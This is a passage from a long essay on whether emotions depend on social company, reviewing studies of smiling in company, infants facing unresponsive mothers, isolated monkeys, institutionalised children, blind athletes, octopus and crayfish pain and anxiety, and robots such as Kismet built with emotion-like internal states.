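Ratings of happiness measure only what people notice and remember of their feelings, not bodily changes or readiness to act, which Scherer also counts as components of emotion. So if two groups report equal happiness, company probably made little difference to the feeling they remember, but other components of the emotion may have differed. Dumouchel could say that company changed the students' dispositions towards their friends, which nobody asked them about. That is possible, but he would then be relying on an emotion that the students did not report and Fridlund did not measure.

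### Different kinds of smile

Fridlund also found that happiness ratings hardly predicted how much individual students smiled, even among those who had come alone. He points out that people differ in the size of their facial muscles and in how they use rating scales, and that electrodes never sit in exactly the same place on two faces. These differences would weaken the correlation even if happier people did smile more, so the finding is not strong evidence that smiles have little to do with happiness.

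The measurements may also have mixed different kinds of smile. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993), in *Behavioral Markers and Recognizability of the Smile of Enjoyment*, studied how women smiled when they watched pleasant films alone and when they took part in a social interaction. In both settings, smiles of enjoyment were smoother and more consistent in length than other smiles. Observers watching the videotapes could also identify them more often than chance.

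Fridlund averaged the muscle activity over the whole tape, so he couldn't tell whether students smiled more often or more strongly, or which kind of smile they made. A student who makes ten smiles of enjoyment when alone might make the same ten with a friend, plus eight friendly ones. The electrodes would then record a large increase even though she enjoyed the tape no more. On this account, some solitary smiles are signs of enjoyment, and company adds smiles of other kinds. Fridlund's results are compatible with this, and he accepts that they don't rule out a role for emotion in either public or private faces.

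### The stimulus matters as well as the company

Fridlund's students all watched the same tape, so his experiment could not show how much smiling depends on the strength of the stimulus. Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995), in *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation*, tested his claim that social context predicts facial expression better than emotion does. They varied the strength of the stimulus, how social the situation was, and the participant's relationship to the audience. Neither emotion nor the social situation alone was enough to predict the strength of people's expressions, which depended on a complex interplay of all three factors.

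Kunz and colleagues' results fit this well. People who were alone smiled more when the heat was painful than when it was harmless, so the stimulus mattered even without company. A partner's presence increased smiling and an experimenter's reduced it, so the relationship mattered too. If only the number of people present mattered, both would have had the same effect. The researchers suspect that smiling at a partner while in pain helps strengthen the bond and secure support. In a separate study of 63 students, however, it made no difference whether the experimenter faced them or sat hidden behind a computer screen.

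Some pleasures may hardly show on a person's face when they are alone. Fridlund mentions an unpublished dissertation from 1979 in which people sat alone and watched clips of a monkey playing, a dog playing and the ocean. They reported equal happiness for all three, but they smiled at the animals and hardly smiled at the ocean. DeLancey's delight at a shiny rock on the beach could be like this, in which case a hidden camera would show him looking at the rock with a blank face. So a lack of expression in someone who is alone is weak evidence that they feel no emotion.

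The gap between what people express and what they report was even larger in a small experiment with preschool children. Addyman, Fogelquist and colleagues (2018), in *Social Facilitation of Laughter and Smiles in Preschool Children*, showed cartoons to twenty children aged two and a half to four. Each child watched one cartoon alone, one with another child and one in a group of six or eight. The children laughed about once per cartoon when alone and about eight times in company. One companion had as much effect as a group. But eleven of the twenty called the cartoon they saw alone "very funny", compared with twelve in pairs and thirteen in groups.

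The researchers doubt that such young children always understood the question, and describe many of their answers as arbitrary. The children were also not strictly alone, because two adults stood just behind them, and some tried to catch an adult's eye when they smiled. Addyman and colleagues were following up a study by Chapman, in which seven- and eight-year-olds also laughed and smiled most when a companion was listening to the same recording. But those who laughed and smiled most also rated it funniest. This again suggests that expression depends both on how amusing something is and on who is there to share it.

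### Newer experiments on faces, gestures and blushing

For *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions*, Heesen, Szenteczki and colleagues (2024) asked 80 students at Durham University, nearly all of them women, to watch twelve short film scenes at home. Four were amusing, four frightening and four neutral. Half of the students watched alone, and half watched beside a friend, relative or partner. Software tracked 18 facial movements from webcam recordings, and the researchers counted gestures around the face, such as covering the mouth or eyes.

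When the researchers averaged all 18 movements, they found no reliable difference between the two groups. The estimated average was higher in company, but the range of plausible values included zero. When they examined the movements separately, they found that students in company moved their mouths, cheeks and jaws more. Movements around the eyes and brows were mostly similar, but students who were alone blinked more. Heesen and colleagues suggest that the lower face is more involved in signalling to others, because people have greater voluntary control over it.

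This partly supports Fridlund, who measured the cheeks, but the evidence for individual movements is weaker than it looks. The analysis of the whole face accounted for each student watching twelve scenes, while the tests of single movements seem to have treated every scene as an independent observation, which makes chance differences more likely to appear significant.

Students also gestured more in company. For frightening scenes, they gestured in 35% of viewings with a companion and 19% of viewings alone. For amusing scenes, the figures were 29% and 17%. This result was borderline, and the researchers don't claim to know what the gestures were for. A hand over the mouth, for example, may hide an expression or emphasise it.

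Heesen and colleagues collected reports of feeling as a back-up but mainly analysed movement, so the study provides little evidence about whether company changed what the students felt. All the students also knew that a camera was recording them. The experimenter said she would not be monitoring them and switched off her own camera, but a student at home could still have imagined someone watching the recording later.

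Riddell, Nikolić and Kret (2025), in *Putting the Social in Emotions*, did find a difference in feeling between people alone and people in company. They filmed 215 people singing a song and solving a puzzle, then gave everyone glowing feedback regardless of performance. About a third were aged three and a half to five, a third were eight to ten, and the rest were adults. The participants then watched their recordings, either alone or with two researchers sitting about a metre away.

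Older children and adults reported more embarrassment at their singing when the researchers were there; the youngest children were not asked. Across all ages, participants' cheeks also warmed slightly more, a sign of blushing. But company did not significantly change how long they showed an embarrassed expression, defined as a smile combined with looking away or tilting the head. This is almost the reverse of Fridlund's result, since company changed the reported feeling but not the expression.

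Company had no such effect on pride. But watching the puzzle recording produced embarrassed expressions about as often as proud ones, so it did not test pride alone, and the results don't establish that embarrassment depends on other people and pride does not. The embarrassment result is easier to interpret, because people are embarrassed about how they appear to others, and two researchers watching a participant sing give her more to be embarrassed about. An appraisal theorist would expect this, since her situation is worse when they are in the room.

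Company might also change feelings through facial expressions. According to the facial feedback hypothesis, making an expression strengthens the corresponding emotion. In a well-known experiment, people found cartoons more amusing when they held a pen between their teeth, which works the smiling muscles, than when they held it between their lips. A later replication with 1,894 participants in several laboratories failed to find this effect. Phaf and Rotteveel noticed that an experimenter had been present in the original study, whereas the replication used a camera to observe participants. They regrouped earlier facial feedback studies and found a medium-sized effect when other people were present and only a small one when they were not.

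If Phaf and Rotteveel are right, smiling improves someone's mood more in company than in private, so feelings would depend on company more than Fridlund's ratings suggest. But they call their analysis exploratory, and an experimenter in the room can also influence people by expecting a particular result. Fridlund's students with an absent friend also showed no such effect, since they smiled a great deal but reported no extra happiness, though his experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

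### Laughter in everyday life

Laboratory experiments can't tell us how often people have emotions when they are alone in ordinary life. Addyman and colleagues report a study from 1989 in which Provine and Fischer asked students to record every instance of laughing, smiling and talking for a week. Laughter was more than 30 times as likely in company as in solitude, and smiling more than six times as likely. (If these figures compare simple totals, they partly reflect how much of the week the students spent with other people.)

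People can be amused by a book without laughing, and the preschool children mostly called their cartoon very funny even when they had watched it in near silence. The students' rare laughter when alone therefore doesn't show that they were rarely amused. A diary of laughter records how often people express amusement, and probably understates how often they feel it. The smaller ratio for smiling suggests that part of the effect of company is to make people louder.

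To measure solitary emotion itself, researchers would have to prompt people at random moments during the day and ask what they were feeling, how strongly, and whether anyone was with them. They should also ask whom, if anyone, the person was thinking about. Otherwise, if a man reports being angry while alone, DeLancey might count this as solitary emotion and Fridlund might count it as a case of an implicit audience. Even with that question, the answers would not give a fair comparison of the same event alone and in company, because people choose much of their company and different things happen to them when they are alone. A man may be sadder on the evenings he spends alone because solitude makes him sad, or he may have stayed at home because he was already sad.

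## Infants, isolated upbringing and solitary animals

A relational theorist can trace an adult's terror in a flood back to the people who comforted him as a baby. Researchers can partly test this explanation by studying creatures with little or no social experience. If emotions arise from social interaction, a monkey raised alone should have abnormal emotions or none, and an animal from a mostly solitary species should have hardly any.

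### Babies and a blank face

In 1978, Edward Tronick and his colleagues had mothers play with their babies and then stop responding. In *Increased Maternal Prenatal Adiposity, Inflammation, and Lower Omega-3 Fatty Acid Levels*, a later study that used the procedure, the mother plays for two minutes, turns away for 15 seconds, and turns back with a blank face for another two minutes. After a second pause, she plays again. While her face is blank, babies typically try several times to get a response, then look sober, turn away and withdraw.

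Even newborns react to a blank face. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, tested 84 babies, none more than four days old, then again about 30 hours later. Both times the babies looked away more, showed more distress and cried more while the face was blank, and some of this continued afterwards. They had interacted with people very little, so babies probably don't need a long social history to be upset by an unresponsive face.

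In older babies, the loss of pleasure is more consistent than the distress. *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants* compared babies in the UK, urban Uganda and rural Uganda. Babies in all three places showed less pleasure during the blank face, but only those in the UK and urban Uganda clearly became more distressed. Similarly, the three- and four-month-olds in *Behavioral and facial thermal variations in 3-to 4-month-old infants* became less sociable without protesting significantly more. The reaction also occurs outside Western cities. According to *Universality without uniformity*, 24 three-month-olds in rural Ecuador looked away from an unresponsive experimenter even more sharply than 20 in Münster, Germany.

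A baby's pleasure fades when her mother stops responding. It would have to fade if the exchange were part of the pleasure, but it would also fade if her mother's attention only caused it, just as a child's delight in a soap bubble ends when the bubble bursts. Distress fits less well with the claim that emotions are partly made of the exchange, because it begins when the exchange breaks down and, at least in newborns, continues after the blank face has gone.

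Dumouchel might answer that a breakdown is itself a salient moment between two agents. But babies also get upset with things that aren't agents. In 1990, Michael Lewis and his colleagues attached a string to babies' arms so that pulling it turned on music and a picture. When the string stopped working, the babies looked angry.

### Live and recorded mothers

A blank face is strange as well as unresponsive, and the strangeness might upset a baby. A 1985 study by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen avoided this problem. Babies aged 6 to 12 weeks saw their mothers over closed-circuit television, first live and then in a recording of the live session. The babies became upset during the recording, in which their mothers smiled and talked as warmly as before but no longer in response to what the babies were doing.

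The recorded mother influenced the baby without being influenced in return, just as the robot with the fixed display influenced Anna. If babies only needed to see a friendly face, the recording should have pleased them as much as the live mother did. So if Murray and Trevarthen's result is right, it is better evidence than babies' reaction to the blank face that their emotions depend on a partner who responds to them.

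Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating it. Philippe Rochat and his colleagues found no such effect in two-month-olds in 1998, but Jacqueline Nadel and her colleagues found one a year later. Babies tire quickly, so they may fuss during a recording simply because it comes later. In *Behavioral responses to in and out of phase communication*, Stormark and Braarud dealt with this by showing babies of two to three months their mothers on live video, then in a recording, then live again. (Later in the session, the mother watched a recording of her baby instead.) If a baby cheers up when the live video returns, tiredness can't explain the fussing.

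Babies may also notice timing when they have no partner. In *Facing the perfect contingency*, Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues showed 14 nine-week-olds live and recorded video of themselves, and the babies reacted differently to the two. Murray and Trevarthen's babies may therefore have noticed, in part, that their own movements no longer affected what they saw, whoever was on the screen.

### How a baby might learn which emotion she has

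Interaction could also gradually teach babies to tell their emotions apart. Gergely and Watson (1996), in *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring*, compare the process to biofeedback, in which an adult watches a display of his own heart rate, for example, and learns to notice and control it.

Suppose a baby is cross because she can't reach a toy. Her father pulls an exaggerated frown and says "Oh, that's *so* annoying!" She is good at detecting what depends on her own behaviour, so she notices that this face appears when she is in this state and not in others. Because he exaggerates, or "marks", the expression, she doesn't take it for anger of his own. After many such episodes she learns which of her sensations and movements go together, and can recognise being cross as a distinct state. The mirroring also helps her to control it. (Some roboticists have built machines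 that learn about emotions from caregivers in a similar way.)

This theory gives the parent an important role, but it gives Dumouchel little support. The father can mirror the baby's crossness only if she is already cross and showing it. His response enables her to recognise and manage the emotion, but she can have it without him.

Psychologists already link synchrony, the close coordination of a parent's behaviour with a baby's, to children's ability to calm themselves and recognise other people's emotions. Atzil and Gendron, in *Synchrony promotes the development of conceptualized emotions*, think it also helps children develop emotions that they understand through concepts. LeDoux believes that someone can be afraid only by applying the concept of fear. If so, a baby who never learned the concept might feel bad without ever being afraid, and by helping a baby learn it, parents would help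 make fear possible.

The evidence that responsive parents have happier babies doesn't show which of these views is right. *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions* describes a study by Erickson and Lowe in which babies of more responsive mothers showed much more positive affect (a correlation of 0.70 before the mothers put on a blank face), while responsiveness had no significant relation to negative affect. But cheerful babies are also easier to respond to, so a baby's mood may affect how responsive the mother is. To find out what depends on company, researchers would have to compare children or animals that had company with others that didn't.

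### Monkeys raised alone

Harry Harlow made this comparison with rhesus monkeys. In total isolation experiments, the subject of *Total social isolation in monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965), a monkey spent its first six months to a year unable to see, hear or touch another monkey. According to *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, at least six months of this consistently caused severe deficits in almost every kind of social behaviour. The monkeys withdrew from others, huddled and rocked, and were abnormally aggressive. Scientific American's *Cruel Experiments on Infant Monkeys Still Happen All the Time* adds that monkeys in Harlow's deprivation experiments mutilated themselves and showed other signs of deep depression and anxiety.

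So distress, and probably fear, developed without any exchange of expressions. If anything, these monkeys had too much of both. They were much worse at playing, mating and looking after infants, all of which normally involve affection or pleasure in others' company.

Harlow also raised monkeys with "surrogate mothers", dummies made of wire or cloth. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow’s Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact* reports that an infant put somewhere new with its surrogate explored, ran back to it when startled, and went out again. Without the surrogate, infants curled up and sucked their thumbs. They cowered from an alarming, noisy toy when they were alone, but attacked the toy when the surrogate was in the cage. The surrogate couldn't respond to an infant's expressions, so affective coordination wasn't what calmed the infants.

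Some of the damage from isolation was reversible. Six-month-old isolates improved only a little with normal monkeys their own age, but recovered when Harlow's group put them with three-month-olds, who were presumably less threatening. Six months without company had therefore not destroyed their capacity for social life, though they still needed company to develop it. A note to Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959) describes other isolates that began to play and groom one another after moving to a zoo, then relapsed when they returned to the laboratory. Their behaviour evidently depended on their present conditions as well as their past.

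According to a Columbia University teaching summary, isolating monkeys after they were 18 months old did not have the same effects. We would expect this if early company is an enabling condition for some emotions, because a monkey that has already had early company can manage without company later.

The experiments have serious limits as evidence about emotion. A monkey alone in a chamber has no company, but it also has little to look at or do, and monotony may explain some of the harm. Researchers also had to infer fear from posture and movement. The isolated monkeys had no social past of their own, but they still inherited their brains from ancestors that had lived in groups.

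### Children in institutions

Baron says even humans who grew up without social contact have emotions when alone. Raising a child in isolation to test this would be unethical. The nearest controlled evidence comes from orphanages, where children do meet adults, though the staff often change and have little time for each child.

In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues randomly assigned half of 136 young children in Romanian institutions to foster families. In later tests, the foster children showed more positive emotion than those who had stayed in the institutions. At four and a half, they were also about half as likely to have an anxiety or depressive disorder.

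Because children were assigned to foster families at random, the results are much stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison between orphans and other children. As in Harlow's results, fear and sadness were common in the deprived group and pleasure was scarcer. However, a foster family also provides toys, quiet and individual attention, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of emotional exchanges. It also doesn't test whether a child needs some human company to feel pleasure at all, because every child had some company.

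Together with the evidence from monkeys, this is good evidence that early company helps primates develop affection, enjoyment and control over their fear. It is also evidence that fear and distress can exist without company. None of it shows that the early interactions are part of the later emotions. Foster parents may have helped a child become cheerful without being part of the happiness he feels alone in his room.

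### Athletes who have never seen a face

Blind people cannot exchange facial expressions by sight. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham compared blind and sighted judo athletes at the 2004 Paralympic and Olympic Games, using more than 4,800 photographs of athletes from 23 countries (Medical Xpress, 2008). About half of the blind athletes had been blind from birth, so they had never seen anyone smile or frown.

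In *Spontaneous facial expressions of emotion of congenitally and noncongenitally blind individuals* (2009), Matsumoto and Willingham reported no differences in facial movements between athletes blind from birth, athletes who lost their sight later and sighted athletes. *Blind Athletes Provide Clues About the Nature of Emotions* (2016), from Matsumoto's company Humintell, explains that gold and bronze medallists were more likely to smile broadly with signs of genuine happiness. Silver medallists, who had just lost a final, were more likely to give fake smiles or look contemptuous or disgusted.

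The losers' faces suggest self-control. In a San Francisco State University news release, Matsumoto said that losers pushed up their lower lips as if to control their expressions, and that many gave social smiles. He argued that people blind from birth could not have learned this by watching others, and suggested that it might be inherited.

The study of blind athletes shows only that they didn't learn their expressions by sight. A blind child hears her parents laugh, feels their faces, and may be told "Don't sulk, shake hands with her" every time she loses. The athletes had plenty of such social experience, so the study doesn't show what their expressions would have been like without it. Nor does it show what they would do alone, since they were in front of opponents and officials. It does count against a version of the relational theory in which people learn their expressions by watching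 one another's faces.

### Pain in octopuses

Octopuses grow up with far less company than orphans do. A mother guards her eggs and usually dies around the time they hatch, so the young fend for themselves. If octopuses have anything like emotions, they don't learn them from a parent.

Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, tested whether pain feels bad to octopuses or only triggers reflexes. She let pygmy octopuses explore a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other, and noted which chamber each preferred. The next day she injected weak acetic acid into one arm of eight octopuses and confined each in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When she let them choose again about five hours later, they avoided that chamber. Seven octopuses given only salt water showed no such change.

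She then tested pain relief by injecting lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into octopuses that had received acid, before confining them in the chamber they had liked least. They came to prefer that chamber. Lidocaine had no such effect on octopuses that weren't in pain, so the octopuses in pain didn't simply like the drug. Edgar Walters, another pain researcher, said in Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* that nobody had tested an invertebrate so carefully.

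However, *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) repeats a criticism by Schnell and colleagues that Crook had no group that received acid and then salt water in place of lidocaine. An octopus that has learned to avoid the chamber where its arm hurt will probably spend more time at the other end, whether or not it felt relief there.

Crook also recorded more than half an hour of activity in the nerves running from the arms towards the brain after an acid injection, and lidocaine quickly stopped it. But she made these recordings after removing the brain, so, as Sinmez and colleagues point out, they can't show that the brain was processing pain. Older experiments do show that the brain matters for learned avoidance. According to *Designing Brains for Pain*, octopuses that had lost the upper part of the brain kept accepting an object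 that gave them electric shocks, while intact octopuses soon learned to reject it.

Even a perfect version of Crook's experiment would show only that an animal can have a lasting bad state without a social upbringing, not that octopuses feel fear or joy. That result would fit poorly with the idea that lasting pain evolved mainly in social species, where others can help an injured animal.

### Anxiety in crayfish

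Anxiety is closer to what people ordinarily call an emotion. Fossat and colleagues (2014), in *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin*, put crayfish one at a time in an underwater maze shaped like a plus sign, with two dark arms and two lit ones. In ten minutes, 55 unstressed crayfish explored the whole maze, spending 43% of their time in the dark arms and 36% in the lit ones. The researchers first exposed other crayfish to repeated electric fields for half an hour, which made them flip their tails to escape. In the maze, these crayfish mostly avoided the lit arms, often stopping at the entrance and turning back. The effect lasted at least 30 minutes and was gone after 90.

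Fossat and colleagues compare this to anxiety rather than fear because the electric field was gone and the maze was a new place. Stressed crayfish went back into the light after receiving chlordiazepoxide, a drug that reduces anxiety in people. The drug made no significant difference to unstressed crayfish, so it hadn't just made the animals more adventurous. The stressed crayfish had more serotonin in their brains, and unstressed ones avoided the light when the researchers injected them with serotonin.

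A later study, *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish*, reports that another crayfish can have the same effect as the electric field. Interaction is only a cause here, because the crayfish is alone when it enters the maze and avoids the light whether a rival or an electrode upset it.

The link between serotonin and anxiety is less clear than the 2014 crayfish study suggests. In *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness*, shore crabs that received a high dose of fluoxetine, an antidepressant that makes more serotonin available, spent about 132 seconds in the dark, compared with 200 for untreated crabs. If crabs work like crayfish, more serotonin should have made them avoid the light. The two studies used different drugs, doses and species, but the contrast shows that researchers can't infer an animal's anxiety directly from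 its serotonin.

### Whether these states are emotions

Everyone in this dispute accepts that stressed crayfish behave differently, but they disagree about what to infer from it. The Scientist's *Anxious Crayfish* quotes the remark that "you cannot ask a crayfish how it feels." Sinmez and colleagues make a similar point about zebrafish, which stayed sluggish after smelling an alarm substance even when researchers moved them to fresh water. The fish were in a lasting defensive state, but the experiment didn't show that they found it unpleasant. LeDoux would say the same of crayfish, and would add that they have no concept of fear to apply.

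Some biologists think the standard of proof for animal sentience is too high. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, a study of prawns, accepts that pain in such animals can't be proved absolutely but calls it unreasonable to conclude that they can't be sentient. Schnell and her colleagues, reviewing the evidence on octopuses and their relatives, use a definition of sentience under which an animal can feel distress without being able to reflect on it. The drug results don't settle the matter. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) found that crabs rubbed a leg after an acid injection and that morphine didn't reduce the rubbing. Barr and Elwood still regard the rubbing as evidence of pain because the crabs directed it at the injured leg.

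We don't need to know what the crayfish feels to make a claim about function, though. Something bad happened to it and put it into a lasting state, which changed what it did in a different place. If that is enough for anxiety, an exchange isn't a necessary part of anxiety. A relational theorist can refuse to call the state an emotion, but would need a better reason than that the crayfish was alone.

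The enabling claim is harder to test with these animals, because the researchers didn't raise them alone from hatching. Fossat and colleagues' crayfish came from a nature reserve, where they had probably fought other crayfish, and Crook bought her octopuses from a dealer. If a crayfish raised in isolation did become anxious in the maze, that would refute only the claim that every creature needs company to develop emotions. A young octopus can feed and hide by itself, but a human baby depends on other people for years and may well need them to develop emotions such as guilt, which no one has found in an octopus.

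## Robots built with emotional states inside them

Fossat's crayfish kept avoiding the light after the electric field had gone, but nobody could directly measure how anxious they were. Engineers can read a robot's emotional state directly, and they can also delete it and run the robot again to see what changes.

### Internal, external and loop designs

Damiano and Dumouchel describe three approaches to building emotional robots. In the internal approach, engineers model the mechanisms that produce emotions in people or animals. In the external approach, they build only the expression. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) mentions a robot face from Tokyo, with hair, teeth and silicone skin, that can recognise and display six preset expressions. In the affective loop approach, the robot and the user respond to each other's expressions, so the user gradually becomes more involved.

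Damiano and Dumouchel compare the internal and external approaches to Searle's distinction between strong AI, which aims to create real minds, and weak AI, which aims only to imitate some of what minds do. They think both approaches have run into trouble, because detailed models of emotion are extremely hard to build and people don't find purely expressive robots convincing. The most advanced loop robots also have internal mechanisms that generate emotions, but engineers model these only loosely on animals or invent them.

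Arbib and Fellous (2004) distinguish emotion's role in communication and social coordination from its role in organising an agent's own behaviour, including what it attends to, learns and does next. The two roles evolved together in animals, but an engineer can build either without the other. A robot alone in a room has little use for communication, so whether it has emotions of its own depends mostly on how its behaviour is organised.

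### Kismet, from stimulus to expression

Kismet is a robot head, one and a half times the size of an adult's, with movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips. Breazeal developed it at MIT to interact with people roughly as a baby does. Its internal states serve mainly to keep an exchange going, so it combines the internal and loop approaches.

1. Kismet has three drives, for people, toys and rest. Each is a number that rises over time unless something satisfies it, as hunger does. It should stay in a middle range. If nobody comes, the social drive becomes under-stimulated, and if someone crowds the cameras, it becomes overwhelmed.
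2. Kismet's software detects the toy's colour, size, speed and distance. Routines called releasers, which the designers wrote by hand, combine these features with the drives. The toy counts as desired if Kismet is currently trying to satisfy its drive for toys, and as undesired if it is trying to satisfy its drive for people. If the toy is too close and too fast, it counts as threatening.
3. The software gives each active releaser three values between −1250 and +1250. Arousal measures how stirring the stimulus is, valence how good or bad it is, and stance whether to approach or withdraw. A threatening toy gets 1200, −1000 and −1000.
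4. Each emotion occupies a region in the space that these three values define. The better the values fit a region, the more activation that emotion gets, and the emotion with the most activation wins.
5. The winning emotion's three values determine Kismet's face, posture and voice. The software blends nine basic postures, so the face can show mild fear or terror and much in between. If the activation is high enough, Kismet also closes its eyes and turns its head away.

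The face reacts at a lower level of activation than the escape behaviour does, so the person with the toy sees a frightened face first and has a chance to back off.

Some of the design came from trial and error. An earlier version of the software averaged all the values. If Kismet was tired when a threatening toy appeared, the low arousal from its fatigue cancelled the high arousal from the toy, and Kismet didn't try to escape. Breazeal added stance because anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, yet anger normally leads to attack and fear to flight. These are good engineering reasons, but they don't show that human emotions work the same way.

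Kismet's design resembles appraisal theories of emotion, since the same toy is good or bad depending on what the robot needs. Hamilton credits Kismet with emotions largely for this reason. Breazeal is more careful, putting "emotion" in quotation marks when drawing an analogy with animals and using a special typeface for the processes in the software.

Cynthia Breazeal tested whether people could recognize Kismet's expressions by showing photographs of seven expressions to 17 people, twelve of them children, and asking them to choose among ten labels. The share of correct answers ranged from 47% for fear to 83% for sorrow, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The test did not show whether Kismet had emotional states, since a well-made mask without any could have done equally well.

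Her study of Kismet's response to tone of voice is more relevant to the affective loop. Five women praised, scolded and soothed the robot, and tried to get its attention. They repeated themselves until its expression changed, and one scolded it in a lower and lower voice until it frowned. Several felt guilty when it looked sad. Sometimes a woman and the robot kept lowering their heads in response to each other. Unlike the robot with the fixed display that Anna might have met, Kismet also changed in ways that affected what it was disposed to do. This is close to what Damiano and Dumouchel mean by affective coordination.

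### A fright in an empty laboratory

Kismet's emotions don't need a partner to set them off, however. Its software calculates the activation of each emotion as follows:

activation = E + B + P − d

E measures how well current events fit the emotion, and B is a constant that makes some emotions easier to set off than others. P is a bonus the emotion gets once it is active, which stops Kismet from switching rapidly between emotions. The decay, d, returns the emotion to its resting level within seconds. Breazeal set the values by experiment, but the values below are invented.

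For fear, let B be 5 and P be 40, and let d grow by 5 every second until it cancels P. Kismet looks frightened when fear is above 30 and turns away when it is above 50. Suppose the laboratory is empty, and a bright mobile comes loose from the ceiling and swings past Kismet's face. E jumps to 60, which brings fear to 65, so Kismet looks frightened and turns away. When the mobile drops out of sight, E returns to zero, but fear is still 40 one second later and only gets back to 5 after eight seconds.

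A ball then rolls off a nearby shelf. The fall is only slightly alarming, with an E of 20, and its effect depends on when it happens.

| When the ball falls | Fear just before | Fear with the ball | What Kismet does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mobile breaks | 5 | 25 | Nothing |
| 2 seconds after | 35 | 55 | Looks frightened and turns away |
| 5 seconds after | 20 | 40 | Looks frightened |
| 8 seconds after | 5 | 25 | Nothing |

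With nobody in the room, Kismet reacts differently to the same ball only because of a number left over from an earlier event. Fossat found the same pattern in crayfish, although their state lasted much longer. This pattern fits the functional sense of having an emotion.

The drives work more slowly. If nobody comes, Kismet's social drive keeps rising, which lowers its valence and arousal. It looks bored and searches for a face, and eventually it looks sad. Breazeal designed the sad face to win sympathy and attention from a caregiver, but Kismet also makes it in an empty room. Its sadness is about people and meant for them, yet it can occur without them, much as a person can be ashamed alone. It would be odd to say that the state becomes an emotion only when somebody arrives, just as it would be for the woman on the flooded roof.

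### Robots that evolved an emotional circuit

Breazeal's team decided what Kismet should find threatening and how it should respond, but Parisi and Petrosino left more of this to simulated evolution. *The other half of the embodied mind* (2011) describes their work, which starts from the observation that animals have to choose between motives as well as act on them. An animal that is excellent at finding both food and water can still die if it keeps looking for food when it needs to drink. On this view, emotions are bodily states that help an animal choose the right motive quickly.

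The robots were computer simulations of a small, round, two-wheeled machine called the Khepera. Each had to collect food and avoid a predator that occasionally appeared. An artificial neural network turned each robot's sensor readings into movements. The researchers let the more successful robots reproduce, with small random changes to the connections in their offspring's networks, so that behaviour improved over the generations.

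The experiment used two evolved populations of robots. All the robots had an ordinary network, but those in one population also had an "emotional circuit", a few extra units that received signals from the predator sensors and could influence the rest of the network. These units responded only above a threshold, and they could stay active after the predator signal had stopped. Evolution set the threshold and the rate at which their activity faded.

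The robots with the circuit lived longer. When the predator appeared, they immediately stopped looking for food and fled, while the others were slower to switch. The circuit also helped with all the other choices the researchers tested, which involved eating or drinking, finding a mate, caring for offspring, and resting after an injury.

This comparison shows that the extra units were useful, which a test of facial expressions can't show, but it doesn't show that they helped because they were emotional. The robots with the circuit had more units, some with a simple memory. A better control group would have the same number of extra units, equally able to stay active, but without the special link to the predator sensors. If those robots did as well, the benefit would come from memory in general.

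The robots' states also developed without social interaction. Each robot lived alone, and the predators, mates and offspring in its world were only objects. Neither it nor its ancestors had exchanged an expression with another robot. Even crayfish, by contrast, descend from animals that fought and mated with each other. If a persistent state that helps a robot choose between eating and fleeing is enough for fear, then fear doesn't need interaction to exist or to develop.

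*The other half of the embodied mind* goes further and calls such emotions "really 'felt' by the robot", meaning that they play a well-defined role in its behaviour. On this definition, "felt" means functional, and the claim doesn't address whether the robot has any subjective experience when it sees the predator.

### Simulated hormones

The emotional circuit influences the robot's other units by sending them signals. Gros thinks real emotions work differently. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin spread through whole regions of the brain, much as hormones spread through the body, and change how cells respond to the signals they receive. Lola Cañamero has built simulated creatures and robots with hormone-like controls.

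In Gros's notation, a neuron's output is 1/(1 + e^−(βr − θ)), where r is the total incoming signal, θ is the neuron's threshold and β is its gain, or how sharply it responds to a change in the signal. Suppose the gain is normally 1 and the threshold is 3. The table compares the effect of an extra signal of 2 with that of a chemical that doubles the gain.

| Incoming signal | Normal output | With an extra signal of 2 | With the gain doubled |
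|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When the incoming signal is 2, adding the extra signal and raising the gain have the same effect. But the extra signal also activates a neuron that is receiving nothing, whereas the higher gain leaves that neuron quiet and widens the gap between it and the neurons that are receiving something. A fright that raised the gain would make a robot react more strongly to whatever it was already sensing, without forcing one particular response.

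Gros concludes that models which only send signals may be useful but won't produce "true synthetic emotions". Neither Kismet nor Parisi and Petrosino's robots meet this standard. But the contrast between signals and chemical control is less sharp than he suggests, because he counts a change in a neuron's threshold as chemical control, and lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 gives exactly the same outputs as adding a constant signal of 2. Only the change in gain has an effect that a constant extra signal can't reproduce.

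It is also unclear why the method should matter so much. Brains may spread chemicals because that is an efficient way to reach millions of cells at once. A computer can reach every unit individually. If the robot then behaves in every situation as it would with chemical signals, someone who defines emotions by their function has no reason to deny that it has them. Someone who thinks emotions require a particular kind of mechanism will disagree, but will need a reason beyond the fact that brains have it.

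### Bodies that can be harmed

If nobody satisfies Kismet's social drive, the number representing that drive goes up and the robot's face droops, but no part of the robot is worse off. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed that a machine with feelings would need a vulnerable body that it had to regulate. Some of Parisi's robots come a little closer to this, since they had to monitor their energy and rest when they were damaged, though their bodies were simulated.

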